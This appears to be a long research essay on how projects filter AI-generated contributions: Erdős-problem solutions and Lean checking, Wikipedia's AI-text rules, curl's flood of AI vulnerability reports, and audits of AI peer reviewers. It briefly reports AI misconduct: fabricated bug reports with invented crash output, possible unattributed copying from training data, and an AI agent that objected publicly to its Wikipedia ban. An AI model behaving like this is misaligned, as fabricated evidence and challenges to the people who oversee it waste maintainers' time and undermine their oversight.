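Most of the misreadings came from technical terms with more than one meaning. A "convolution", for example, combines two sequences, but its nth term can use pairs of positions that add up to n (additive convolution) or multiply to n (Dirichlet convolution). Bloom explains on his site which conventions it follows, but nobody had given Aletheia that explanation. It often used a meaning that was legitimate elsewhere but made the problem much easier.

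In other cases the question was misstated on the website or in Erdős's own papers. Problem 75 is to find an infinite network with two properties. Colouring it so that linked points have different colours must take uncountably many colours, yet every finite piece of it must contain a large group of points with no links between them. Aletheia correctly answered the question on the website, but outside experts then explained that it was not the intended one. Erdős had misstated the question in a 1995 paper, and the site had copied it accurately.

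The listed wording of a stronger version of problem 75 left out the intended limit on how many points the infinite network may have, and Aletheia's network exceeded that limit. Aletheia's proof also contained an invalid step, which the mathematicians repaired by adding an assumption. A reader could have found that step by going through the proof, but had to know the subject to notice the missing limit.

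Searching the literature is slow for a different reason. Finding an earlier solution shows that a result isn't new, but one may still exist if nobody finds it. Problem 1089 is answered by an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have realised they had solved an Erdős problem. Problem 397 turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team. As the search went on, the number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five. Quanta Magazine later reported four, which fits Feng and colleagues' warning that their count was an upper limit.

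AI also makes it harder to tell who deserves credit. Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning logs to make sure it had not copied the three rediscovered solutions directly. But it could have learned them in training and reproduced them without attribution, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

A perfect proof checker would have rejected DeepMind's 137 wrong answers and passed the 63 technically correct ones, but 79% of those 63 did not answer the intended question. Feng and colleagues conclude that formal verification cannot help with any of these difficulties, which seems slightly too strong. If someone who knows the conventions writes the question in Lean first, an AI cannot pick the wrong kind of convolution. But Lean would have accepted a solution to the flawed version of problem 75, and it cannot check whether a result is new.

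### Writing the question in Lean first

Google DeepMind started Formal Conjectures, a public collection of mathematical conjectures stated in Lean, in May 2025. A blog post from late 2025, *Formalization of Erdős problems*, reports that about 240 of the more than 1,100 problems on Bloom's site had Lean statements, but only 17 had Lean solutions.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports a run in which another DeepMind team tried 353 open Erdős problems that already had Lean statements. The team solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. The December run had produced five new solutions from 700 problems, though the two runs used different systems and sets of problems. Lean checked the proofs in the later run, so mathematicians did not have to read through failed ones, but the team had to leave out every problem that nobody had yet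 stated in Lean.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's progress, turned this approach into a benchmark. Bloom chose 68 open problems he considered important and difficult, and an AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite Tao's complaint that companies announce successes without disclosing how many problems they tried, what it cost or how much people helped. The benchmark fixes the problems and the budget in advance and counts the failures.

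In the first results, published on 1 September 2026, each model had $300 and 72 hours per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved three more. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed. Those failures used computing time but no mathematician's time, whereas in December people had to read 137 wrong answers to find out that they were wrong.

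A Lean requirement also causes false rejections. A model that finds a correct proof but cannot translate it into Lean within the budget scores nothing, and the translation can be far longer than the written proof. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof was 18 pages. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof used a deep theorem that was not yet in Mathlib.

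The statements can also be wrong. Fifty of the 68 came from Formal Conjectures, and Epoch AI had an AI system write the other 18. They passed a first review, but Epoch AI acknowledges that its staff are not Lean experts, and it was looking for outside reviewers. An error in a statement could make a famous problem easy, as the mistakes on Bloom's site did. However, correcting a statement once fixes it for every later attempt at the problem.

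### 372 results at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released its 722 papers, covering 372 problems from across mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, so it announced results on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI says it completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, far less time than a mathematician would need to read most of the papers.

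Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October it had repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in research at this level.

OpenAI's withdrawal rate of 0.4% (three out of 722) isn't directly comparable to DeepMind's 68.5% error rate. DeepMind's mathematicians went through every answer that the AI checker had passed, whereas OpenAI chose what to publish, and four days was not long enough for outsiders to check it all. OpenAI's true error rate is probably still much lower than DeepMind's was, since the models are better and Lean has checked many of the proofs. But for the papers without Lean proofs, the number of withdrawals mostly reflects how much people have read so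 far.

Some results are much easier to check than the length of their papers suggests. One 199-page paper limits where the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the spacing of prime numbers, can equal zero. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so a mathematician who reads Lean can quickly see what the paper proves. Someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check.

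Another paper, 62 pages long, settles whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. It relies on two other new papers from the same release, and no one had confirmed either of them by 10 October. Anyone who wants to rely on the 62-page paper has to check all three.

In a companion paper, nine leading mathematicians commented on the unit distance proof and its importance. Doing the same for 372 results would take more than 3,300 expert readings. Outsiders also have less information than DeepMind's own team had. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so nobody outside the company can check the reasoning behind the rest for signs of copying. An advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on closed models. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge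 its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI refused, arguing that testing its internal models helps it develop tools for science.

### A wiki and a registry

As AI solutions accumulated, Tao started a public wiki that tracks and classifies AI contributions to the Erdős problems. The categories matter because newspapers and social media may call a problem "solved" whether an AI devised a proof, rediscovered one or looked one up. A public record is also easy to correct. By early 2026, people had found earlier solutions to at least three problems after someone announced an AI solution as new.

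Even when a solution comes with Lean code, readers have to confirm that the code proves what its author claims. Tao writes in *Palomar*, a post on the blog What's new, that this is hard for people who are not Lean experts. The post announces the opening of a registry, also called Palomar, that takes over the mechanical checks.

Palomar's submission template separates what people should read from what software can check. The theorem's statement goes in one file of at most 1,000 lines, and the proof goes elsewhere. Comparator checks the proof against the statement. The proof may use any published code, however messy, but the statement may take definitions only from Lean itself, Mathlib, Tau Ceti and CSLib, a computer-science library. Palomar prominently flags any statement that uses Tau Ceti or CSLib, because readers then have more definitions to trust.

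Authors must also say how they used automation, where the result comes from and whether anyone has reviewed it. If they are formalising a published theorem, they must cite it. Only someone responsible for the work, or someone with that person's permission, may submit it. This makes it harder for a newcomer to submit a chatbot's output without taking responsibility for it.

Palomar states that a theorem can pass its check without being important, new or peer-reviewed, and without matching the source it cites. Authors have to state whether their result is new, but DeepMind's experience suggests readers should treat that claim as provisional. The registry mainly helps by sparing experts the routine checks and giving them a short file to read.

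### What reviewers found in proofs that compile

*FormaTheoria* (2026) describes an AI-built Lean project of over 994,000 lines that works towards the classification of finite simple groups. Lean had accepted every part, but reviewers who compared it with the published mathematics sent back 11 of the 14 sections in one portion at first review. This is only one project, and some of the changes may have been small, but the result suggests that errors in translating mathematics into Lean are common enough to justify having someone read every important statement.

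Ilin and Nugent (2026), in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, looked at a different weakness. (A "sorry" is a placeholder in Lean for a missing proof.) They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a textbook proof of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a graduate-level result in geometry, and asked it to prove the theorem in Lean. They wrote the theorem's statement themselves, using only Mathlib's definitions, so the AI could not make it trivial by changing what the terms meant. After nine days, the AI had completed a proof of about 5,000 lines, which Ilin and Nugent say would have been impossible a year earlier.

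One of them, a Lean expert, then spent a week reviewing the code as if it were meant for a library. The AI had made 62 definitions, and the expert found only one that was done properly. One gave a new name to the statement that n is smaller than a space's dimension, which was already short enough to write out. Another saved a single character of typing. Two others were essentially the same definition under different names. Lean's automatic tools may not treat a new name as equivalent to the old one, so theorems about the original can become harder to use.

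The AI then spent about two weeks working through the expert's comments. When the expert asked for a particular theorem to cover more cases, the AI did it, even when that meant rewriting a lot of code. It found almost no such improvements by itself, and its definitions did not get noticeably better. It did well on requests with a clear test for completion, such as removing a name everywhere, but struggled when it had to guess what future users would need.

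This was one project from spring 2026, and the reviewer co-authored the study. The theorem is true and correctly stated, so these faults matter only to people who want to build on the code. Ilin and Nugent recommend that experts focus on definitions, statements and overall organisation, and give AI the repairs with a definite end point.

The same division of labour makes sense for the Erdős problems. Proof checking has kept up with the models wherever someone had already written a good Lean statement, because computers can reject any number of failed attempts. AI also helps search the literature. For example, Aletheia had found the earlier solution to problem 333 before Barreto announced a new one. But people still had to decide for each result whether it was new and important.

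The experts who can do this are volunteers, and some are losing interest. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, has stopped trying now that AI can solve them, and Tao has stepped back from the community to do other work. Their time is most useful when they settle what a question means, because every later attempt can use the result. An alignment forum can save less time this way, because newcomers usually bring their own questions as well as their answers.

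## How do Wikipedia and open-source software projects filter contributions?

Wikipedia and open-source software projects have accepted work from strangers for over two decades, mostly without an answer key or a proof checker. Wikipedia publishes most edits immediately, and volunteers and software then look for bad ones to undo. Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse, usually keep a proposed change out of the program until someone in charge has reviewed it.

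The better order depends on how much damage a bad contribution does before someone removes it. Suppose a share p of contributions is bad, and each bad one costs H if it goes live, counting both the harm to readers and the work of undoing it. Checking a contribution beforehand costs r, and delaying a good one costs D. If reviewers never make mistakes, the average cost per contribution is

- pH for publishing first
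- r + (1 − p)D for reviewing first

Suppose a check takes five minutes and delaying a good contribution does harm equivalent to one lost minute. If 5% of contributions are bad, publishing first is better as long as each bad one does less than 119 minutes' worth of damage ((5 + 0.95)/0.05). If half are bad, the limit falls to 11 minutes. A flood of poor AI-written work can therefore make publishing first a mistake for a project that it used to suit, even if each bad contribution does no more harm than before.

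H is usually small on Wikipedia, because the site keeps every earlier version of an article and anyone can restore one in seconds. In software, H can be very large. According to *The pressure*, by curl's founder, Stenberg, this program and code library for transferring data has perhaps thirty billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. A flaw released in curl stays on each device until its maker or owner installs a corrected version.

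Reviewing changes before publishing them can also fail simply because reviews take too long. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the AI model Grok, puts users' suggested changes in a review queue. Some used to get a decision within minutes, but Lawfare, a publication on law and security, found suggestions that had waited more than six weeks. Even the news that SpaceX had sold shares to the public was stuck in the queue.

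### How ClueBot NG sets its threshold

Wikipedia's first filter is automatic. ClueBot NG, a program that has run on the English Wikipedia since 2010, scores each edit for how much it looks like vandalism and reverts edits that score above a threshold. To set the threshold, its operators first decide what share of good edits they are willing to revert by mistake (the false-positive rate). They then run the program on edits that people have already labelled and that were not used in training, and set the threshold at the score that only the chosen share of good edits exceeds.

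That choice determines how much vandalism the bot catches. A 2024 copy of Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG* gives a catch rate of about 55% for an old setting of 0.25% and about 40% for the stricter 0.1% then in use. The table applies these rates to 100,000 edits, assuming 5,000 are vandalism.

| False-positive rate | Vandalism reverted | Vandalism missed | Good edits reverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 3,000 | 95 |
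| 0.25% | 2,750 | 2,250 | about 238 |

At the strict setting, about one revert in 22 is a mistake. The looser setting adds about 890 reverts, and one in six of those is a mistake. Reverting a good edit is worse than missing vandalism, because people can still catch the vandalism that the bot misses, while a newcomer whose good edit disappears may not come back. The threshold that classifies the most edits correctly gets over 90% of them right, but choosing it would treat both kinds of error as equally bad.

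During ClueBot NG's trial, one editor listed good-faith edits that the bot had reverted, and another wrote that it was discouraging to feel like prey to a machine and then face an arduous appeal (Wikipedia, *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2*, 2010). The reply was that some mistakes were inevitable and that editors had generally accepted a mistaken-revert rate of 0.25% in exchange for removing so much vandalism.

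### Patrollers, protected pages and earned rights

Volunteers patrol the list of recent changes for damage the bot leaves. Software flags edits for them to check, using a much looser threshold than the bot's, because a false alarm here only makes a patroller glance at a good edit and doesn't remove anyone's work. Wikimedia's *more better model information and threshold optimizations* gives figures for an older model on the English Wikipedia. At one setting, the model caught 90.8% of damaging edits while clearing 74.3% of all edits, which left patrollers about a quarter to read. With the numbers in the table, they would read 25,700 edits to find 4,540 bad ones. More than four in five flagged edits would be fine, so the setting would be far too loose for a bot that reverted edits by itself.

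Researchers did even better on Wikidata, a database of facts that volunteers also edit. Their filter caught 89% of vandalism and cut patrollers' workload by 98%. It relied mainly on who had made an edit and only slightly on the edit itself, so a correct change by an unknown editor was more likely to be flagged than the same change by a regular.

Wikipedia volunteers check new articles, which need more attention than edits to established ones because there may be nobody watching the page yet. Administrators can also protect a page that attracts disruptive edits by restricting which accounts can edit it. The usual first level of protection requires an account to be at least four days old and have made at least ten edits. A higher level requires 30 days and 500 edits.

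Accounts get these rights automatically, so a newcomer does not need to know anyone. But edit counts measure activity rather than quality. Ten spelling corrections take a few minutes, and an AI agent could make 500 harmless edits overnight. The agent could not shorten the 30-day wait, but someone could wait it out with a dozen accounts at once. The thresholds therefore work well against people acting on impulse but less well against anyone prepared to wait.

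### Wikipedia's rules on AI text

A deleted Wikipedia article is harder to restore than a reverted edit. Wikipedia's *Criteria for speedy deletion* explains that only administrators can bring a deleted page back, so editors normally discuss a deletion first. That discussion usually takes a week, but a chatbot can write an article in a minute, so in August 2025 editors let administrators delete some AI-generated articles immediately. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, one editor says that people's ability to generate bogus content quickly is a problem if nobody can delete it just as quickly.

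Wikipedia's speedy deletion rule for AI-generated articles covers only those with unmistakable signs that nobody checked them. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* lists these signs: references to papers that do not exist, references on an unrelated subject, and leftover chatbot phrases such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". Like arXiv's one-year suspension, the rule mainly catches careless authors.

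Real sources that do not support the text are harder to catch. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, gives the example of an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. Its AI-written passages cited German and French works that exist but were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism. Volunteers have to open the sources to discover this. One volunteer has built an AI tool to help, but it also makes mistakes. A high score from an AI-text detector is not enough for speedy deletion, so Wikipedia trusts detectors less than LessWrong does.

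*Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how Wiki Education, which trains new editors, spot-checked newcomers' work, mainly to see whether the citations were real. In January 2026 the organisation warned that chatbot text often can't be verified in the sources it cites. Software can check that a reference exists, but this catches only some of the errors.

The rules on writing with AI became stricter at about the same time. A November 2025 guideline, quoted by Willison (2025), said only that editors should not use LLMs to create new articles from scratch. In March 2026, more than 40 editors discussed a replacement and overwhelmingly supported it (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). The new guideline prohibits using LLMs to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use an LLM to translate articles, or to suggest copyedits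 to their own writing if it adds no content (Boing Boing, 2026, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*).

Wikipedia's volunteers also have to deal with AI-written text already on the site. If someone has added 200 AI-written paragraphs and each takes 20 minutes to check against its sources, a full review takes about 67 hours. Wikipedia's *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* lets volunteers skip that review. Once editors have established that a user has a history of adding AI text, and later contributions fit the same pattern, anyone may revert the user's edits without reading them. Articles written almost entirely by that user can be deleted after five days if nobody objects. The person removing the text must link to a discussion that justifies the removal. If the user is blocked, editors wait before removing the text, usually for about a week, to allow time for an appeal.

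Anyone can reverse a removal, but they must first check all the content and its sources, and they then take responsibility for it. Text is therefore checked this thoroughly only when somebody wants it enough to do the work, and some sound paragraphs will be lost because nobody does. That loss is tolerable on Wikipedia, where someone else can write about the same subject later, but it would be riskier for original research, which might exist nowhere else. The procedure also depends on linking contributions to one person, so someone who spreads AI text over many accounts is harder to catch.

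Princeton researchers estimated that about 5% of 3,000 Wikipedia articles created in August 2024 were AI-generated, and *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* estimates the influence of LLMs on articles at about 1% in certain categories. These figures mostly describe the time before the new rules and do not show how often editors enforcing the rules catch AI text or wrongly punish human writers. Human writers do seem to be punished sometimes. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor with 16 years' experience describes being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article and having formal complaints rejected. This is one side of one dispute, but it suggests that a long record does not always protect an editor.

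Editors have also banned an AI agent called Tom, which had written articles on Constitutional AI and scalable oversight, two subjects in alignment research. The agent objected in blog posts, quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, that its edits cited verifiable sources. Wikipedia has long required people to get approval before running a bot, so good sources alone would not have made the edits acceptable.

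### Contributors, reviewers and maintainers

In a typical open-source project, a contributor proposes a change and software runs the project's tests on it. Reviewers read the code and ask for corrections. A maintainer then decides whether to merge the change, and the maintainers will have to look after the code after the contributor leaves. In a small project, the same person may review the change and decide whether to merge it. Mathlib separates the two roles, as described earlier, even though Lean has already checked the proofs.

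Review misses some flaws, so projects also need a way to receive reports about code they have already released. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes curl's process. In September 2025, curl's security team had seven experienced maintainers, who had handled almost 600 reports in just over six years and usually sent a first response within an hour. For each report, the team has to work out whether the problem is real, whether it is a vulnerability (a flaw an attacker could use) and how serious it is.

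curl's maintainers cannot safely reject doubtful reports just to save time. If they wrongly accept a report, they waste some days on a flaw that does not matter, but if they wrongly reject one, a security hole stays open on billions of devices. The risk is smaller for a forum moderator who turns away doubtful posts, because readers will probably never notice what they missed.

### The end of curl's bug bounty

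In April 2019, curl began offering money for vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a website that manages bug bounties. It paid a little over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 only about 5% did. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about 20% of that year's submissions were AI slop. The other reports were also bad more often than in earlier years, and he suspected that AI had misled some of the people who wrote them.

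The worst reports were fabricated. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one that named a nonexistent function and gave invented debugger output as evidence of a crash that never happened.

curl tried cheaper remedies first. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, summarised them from a talk that Stenberg gave in early 2026. The team asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banning people did little good, because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming reduced the reports somewhat but did not end them.

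The curl project stopped paying for security reports at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting to GitHub. Some people had suggested charging a small fee for each report, but Stenberg thought that international payments would create work and that a fee would keep out some people with real findings. Reports dropped sharply in February. But GitHub lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports, so in March the project returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports. The number of reports rose again, and their quality was much better.

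| Period | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | Just over 15% |
| 2025 | Two to four a week | About 5% |
| March and April 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

Better AI seems to have done more to reduce curl's slop than ending the bounty did, though ending it probably helped for a few weeks by giving people less reason to invent vulnerabilities. When someone online asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that it had changed nothing and "the tooling changed". People from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, confirmed that they were seeing the same trend when he asked around for *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Before the bounty ended, similar projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby and Node, had not had curl's surge, so money alone does not explain the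 slop.

### Better reports, more work

The improvement lasted, and in October Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that made-up reports had practically disappeared, although all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months had involved AI. By then the maintainers were working harder than ever. A fabricated report can waste hours, but when a vulnerability is real, the team also has to write a patch and an advisory and find out which versions are affected. The team would confirm about one vulnerability every seven weeks if it received three reports a week and confirmed 5% of them, but about one a week if it received a report a day and confirmed 15%.

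Before the middle of 2026, curl was getting more than one report a day. Stenberg wrote that he was spending nearly all his working days on them and that his wife was worried about his hours. In his October slides, he says that assessing a report takes hours to days and that better reports take longer. He also quotes an estimate from Contrast Security, a software security company, for scanning a business application with AI. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, having engineers sort through them would cost about $128,000, roughly 400 times as much as the scan.

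The curl team refused vulnerability reports for all of July. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested, reviewed neglected contributions and had no emergencies, though he did not yet know whether any attacker had benefited. The pause did not reduce the flow of reports in the longer run. In mid-October curl published 24 vulnerabilities with a single release, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*, and about ten new reports a day arrived over the following days.

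Submissions to LessWrong were already shifting the same way by early 2026, so alignment researchers may also face more papers worth reading carefully.

### Serious reports in private, minor ones in public

curl's next response was to sort reports by how much harm a mistake could do. Since 26 October 2026, as Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, announced, people have had to file vulnerabilities of low or medium severity as public issues on GitHub. Only high and critical ones stay private. In recent years, the team could quickly tell that over 90% of submissions were below high.

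Publishing a flaw before fixing it gives attackers more time to use it, but Stenberg accepts this for minor flaws because the damage is limited. A reporter might also mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and publish it, but he thinks the risk is low because reporters almost never understate what they have found. The benefit is that outsiders can help assess reports and check the fixes. Researchers using AI already search each release for mistakes in curl's latest fixes, and he would like them to do this before the release.

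Each public report is first labeled as awaiting assessment, and later by severity or as not a vulnerability. Anyone can comment, and the team will reconsider if someone argues convincingly (Stenberg, 2026, in *Scrutinize our assessments*). This is fairer to outsiders than a private decision and gives people a chance to correct false rejections. Mistakes are also easier to find than in LessWrong's log, because the discussion stays attached to the report.

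Early results are mixed. In one week in mid-November, the team received eight reports, none of them a real vulnerability. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] November 21, 2026*, found it convenient that these were already on GitHub, where the team could relabel them as ordinary bugs. He also thought the public issues gave newcomers more places to start. But each report still takes as much work as before, so the change helps only as long as enough people volunteer to share the work.

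### Requiring a demonstration

A project can require bug reports to include a reproducer, which is a short program or set of steps that makes the problem appear. Preparing one used to take skill and effort, so it also showed that the reporter was serious, but now it takes only a prompt or two. Unlike fluent prose, a reproducer is still useful when it is easy to produce, because a maintainer can run it and see whether the reported crash happens.

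A curl maintainer had enrolled the project in OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for finding vulnerabilities in open-source code. In November, the service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once, all with reproducers. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports the team's verdicts.

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
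| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The wrong one recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 had found a real fault, so these reports were far better than the fabrications of 2025. Most fell short because the fault was not important enough. Many AI-found problems occur only with a combination of options that nobody is likely to use, and a reproducer demonstrates them as convincingly as it does dangerous ones. The 11% is not strictly comparable with the 15–16% from spring, because curl had meanwhile raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability.

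As with the Erdős problems, someone who knew the field had to judge how much each correct result mattered. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. A second batch of 25, all of low severity, arrived in early December, and the team postponed it until after the next release.

A reproduction requirement is hard to cheat and puts outsiders at little disadvantage, since the program runs the same way whoever wrote it. An alignment paper could meet it by including code that reruns the experiment. Reviewers would then know the experiment produces the reported numbers, but would still have to judge whether it supports the paper's claims about AI systems.

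### Caps on unfinished work

The number of AI-assisted pull requests, which propose changes to curl's code, rose steeply in the autumn of 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, complained that their quality was uneven and that people pasted long AI-written explanations instead of answering in their own words. He suspected that some contributors did not understand the change their AI agent had made. In response, curl limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI.

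arXiv's monthly limit is also two, but it works differently. A fast, careful author on curl can submit a third change as soon as the maintainers have dealt with one of the first two. Someone who sends in poor work and cannot fix it has to withdraw it or wait. The cap therefore slows people down roughly in proportion to how much trouble their work causes. It could also penalise good contributors when the reviewers are slow, and anyone can evade it with a second account.

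The cap has not obviously discouraged newcomers. By early December, curl had merged code from more people in 2026 than in any previous year, including a record number of first-time authors, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*. He thinks AI gives many newcomers the help and confidence they need. By late November, 14 people had each had at least ten changes merged that year, and five of them were newcomers. Most of these contributions probably predate the cap, so they are weak evidence of its effect, but they show that some AI-assisted newcomers become regular contributors. Maintainers still review every change by hand, with help from AI reviewers, and Stenberg now spends more of his time on reviews.

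### Vouching and reputation

Vouching means that a newcomer needs a trusted member to answer for them. In Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, people without upload rights have long relied on an existing developer to check and upload their software packages. arXiv's endorsements and ACL Rolling Review's requirement of a qualified reviewer work on the same principle. The person who vouches may know things that a stranger couldn't tell from the work, such as whether the author can explain it.

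Vouching favours insiders more than the other measures do because, unlike Liam Price, many newcomers have no friend to introduce them. It is also easy to abuse if members risk nothing by vouching, since they can endorse people as a favour or for money. A project can discourage this by barring members from vouching if the newcomers they endorse repeatedly submit bad work. The evidence that vouching works is weak. arXiv's submissions kept rising after it required endorsements from new authors, but that does not show whether the quality of submissions changed.

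Projects can also judge contributors by their own record. Stenberg would like a reporting system that could limit new accounts and factor in people's behavior in other projects. A newcomer could build such a record without knowing anyone. Merged changes are better evidence than Wikipedia's edit counts because a maintainer has reviewed each change.

A contributor with a good record can still be malicious. A contributor known as Jia Tan did useful work on the compression tool xz for over two years and became one of its maintainers, then hid a backdoor in it in 2024. The engineer Andres Freund discovered it only because he wondered why logins had become half a second slower. Earning that much trust used to take a person years of work, but AI agents can now do much of that work for many accounts at once.

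## Can AI reviewers do the checking?

An AI review takes minutes and often costs less than a dollar, so AI is an obvious remedy for a shortage of reviewers. But it does some parts of the job much better than others. Reviewers look for errors, run the author's code, check that the cited sources support the claims, and judge whether the result is new and important. AI can also help people improve the reviews they write themselves.

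### 22,977 AI reviews in a day

The largest field test took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of 22,977 submissions received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 assessed each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code and search the web, and it then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Reviewing all the submissions took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. The AI gave no scores and did not recommend whether to accept a paper.

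Authors and committee members could then rate the reviews in a survey. Respondents rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine measures. The AI reviews' biggest lead was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, make technical errors of their own and give wrong or unhelpful suggestions. Overall, 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

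However, only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. Members may have mostly found that it confirmed what they already thought, or they may have ignored it. About 47% said the AI review had found something a human reviewer would have had difficulty catching, and 49% said it had missed something a human would probably have caught.

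The survey is weak evidence that the AI reviews were better. People chose whether to respond, and only 2,009 of the 5,834 responses were about AI reviews. Authors gave 65% of the responses about human reviews but 29% of those about AI reviews, so the overall averages partly compare different groups. The AI reviews also had no scores, so authors had less reason to resent them.

A more basic problem is that people cannot mark a review down for missing an error they don't know about, so a long, fluent review that misses a fatal flaw can look thorough to every reader.

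### Planting errors to see who finds them

A better test is to plant errors in papers and count how many a reviewer finds, much as Space Warps tested volunteers on simulated lenses. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, using 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, all too recent to be in the models' training data. They had an AI insert 357 errors, such as a flipped sign in an equation, percentages that add up to more than 100, or a citation that reverses the cited paper's conclusion. Twelve AI reviewers read the altered papers, and also clean copies so that false alarms could be counted.

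In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) used papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics, in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*. Biswas and colleagues tested the AAAI system on 783 altered papers from the previous year's conference. A test in *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. Dycke and Gurevych (2026) had built that set for *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, to see whether AI reviewers notice bad reasoning.

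| Test | Field | Errors found by the best system |
|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | 81% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight fields | 72% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | 71% |
| Litvak | Psychology | 71% |
| Biswas and colleagues | AI | 64% |
| *ProReviewer* | Errors of reasoning | 27% |

The 27% came from a small model, but other methods running on a model about 50 times larger found at most 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a stronger model, found 70% of the reasoning errors that Nguyen and colleagues planted. Models released since then would probably find more.

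How many errors an AI reviewer finds depends heavily on the model and its instructions. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence prompt, the models found 12%, 37% and 60% of the astrophysics errors. Two small models that other researchers had trained specifically for reviewing found under 3%. A venue that says only that it uses AI review therefore tells authors very little about how well it checks their papers.

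*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites controlled trials in which human reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in a manuscript, and training helped little. Most of the detection rates for AI reviewers are at least twice as high. But the comparison is rough, because the AI tests used different errors and did not give the same altered papers to people.

Tests with planted errors may also overstate how well AI reviewers perform. LLMs wrote most of the errors, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that LLMs may notice such mistakes easily. No one knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. The models found nearly every error in Litvak's first set, so he made it harder by deleting information as well as inserting mistakes.

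All seven errors that no system found were deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about preregistration and about having reported every measure and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, but no AI reviewer pointed this out. AI reviewers could miss similar omissions in alignment research. If a newcomer disables part of a neural network but never disables a random part for comparison, everything in the paper may be correct even though it lacks a necessary experiment.

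An AI reviewer sometimes finds an error but leaves it out of the review. *ProReviewer* describes errors that appeared in the system's notes but not in its final report. At AAAI, the stage that looked for flaws in a paper's significance found 53% of them, but only 45% made it into the finished review. A venue that keeps the notes can recover some of the omitted errors.

### Running code and opening sources

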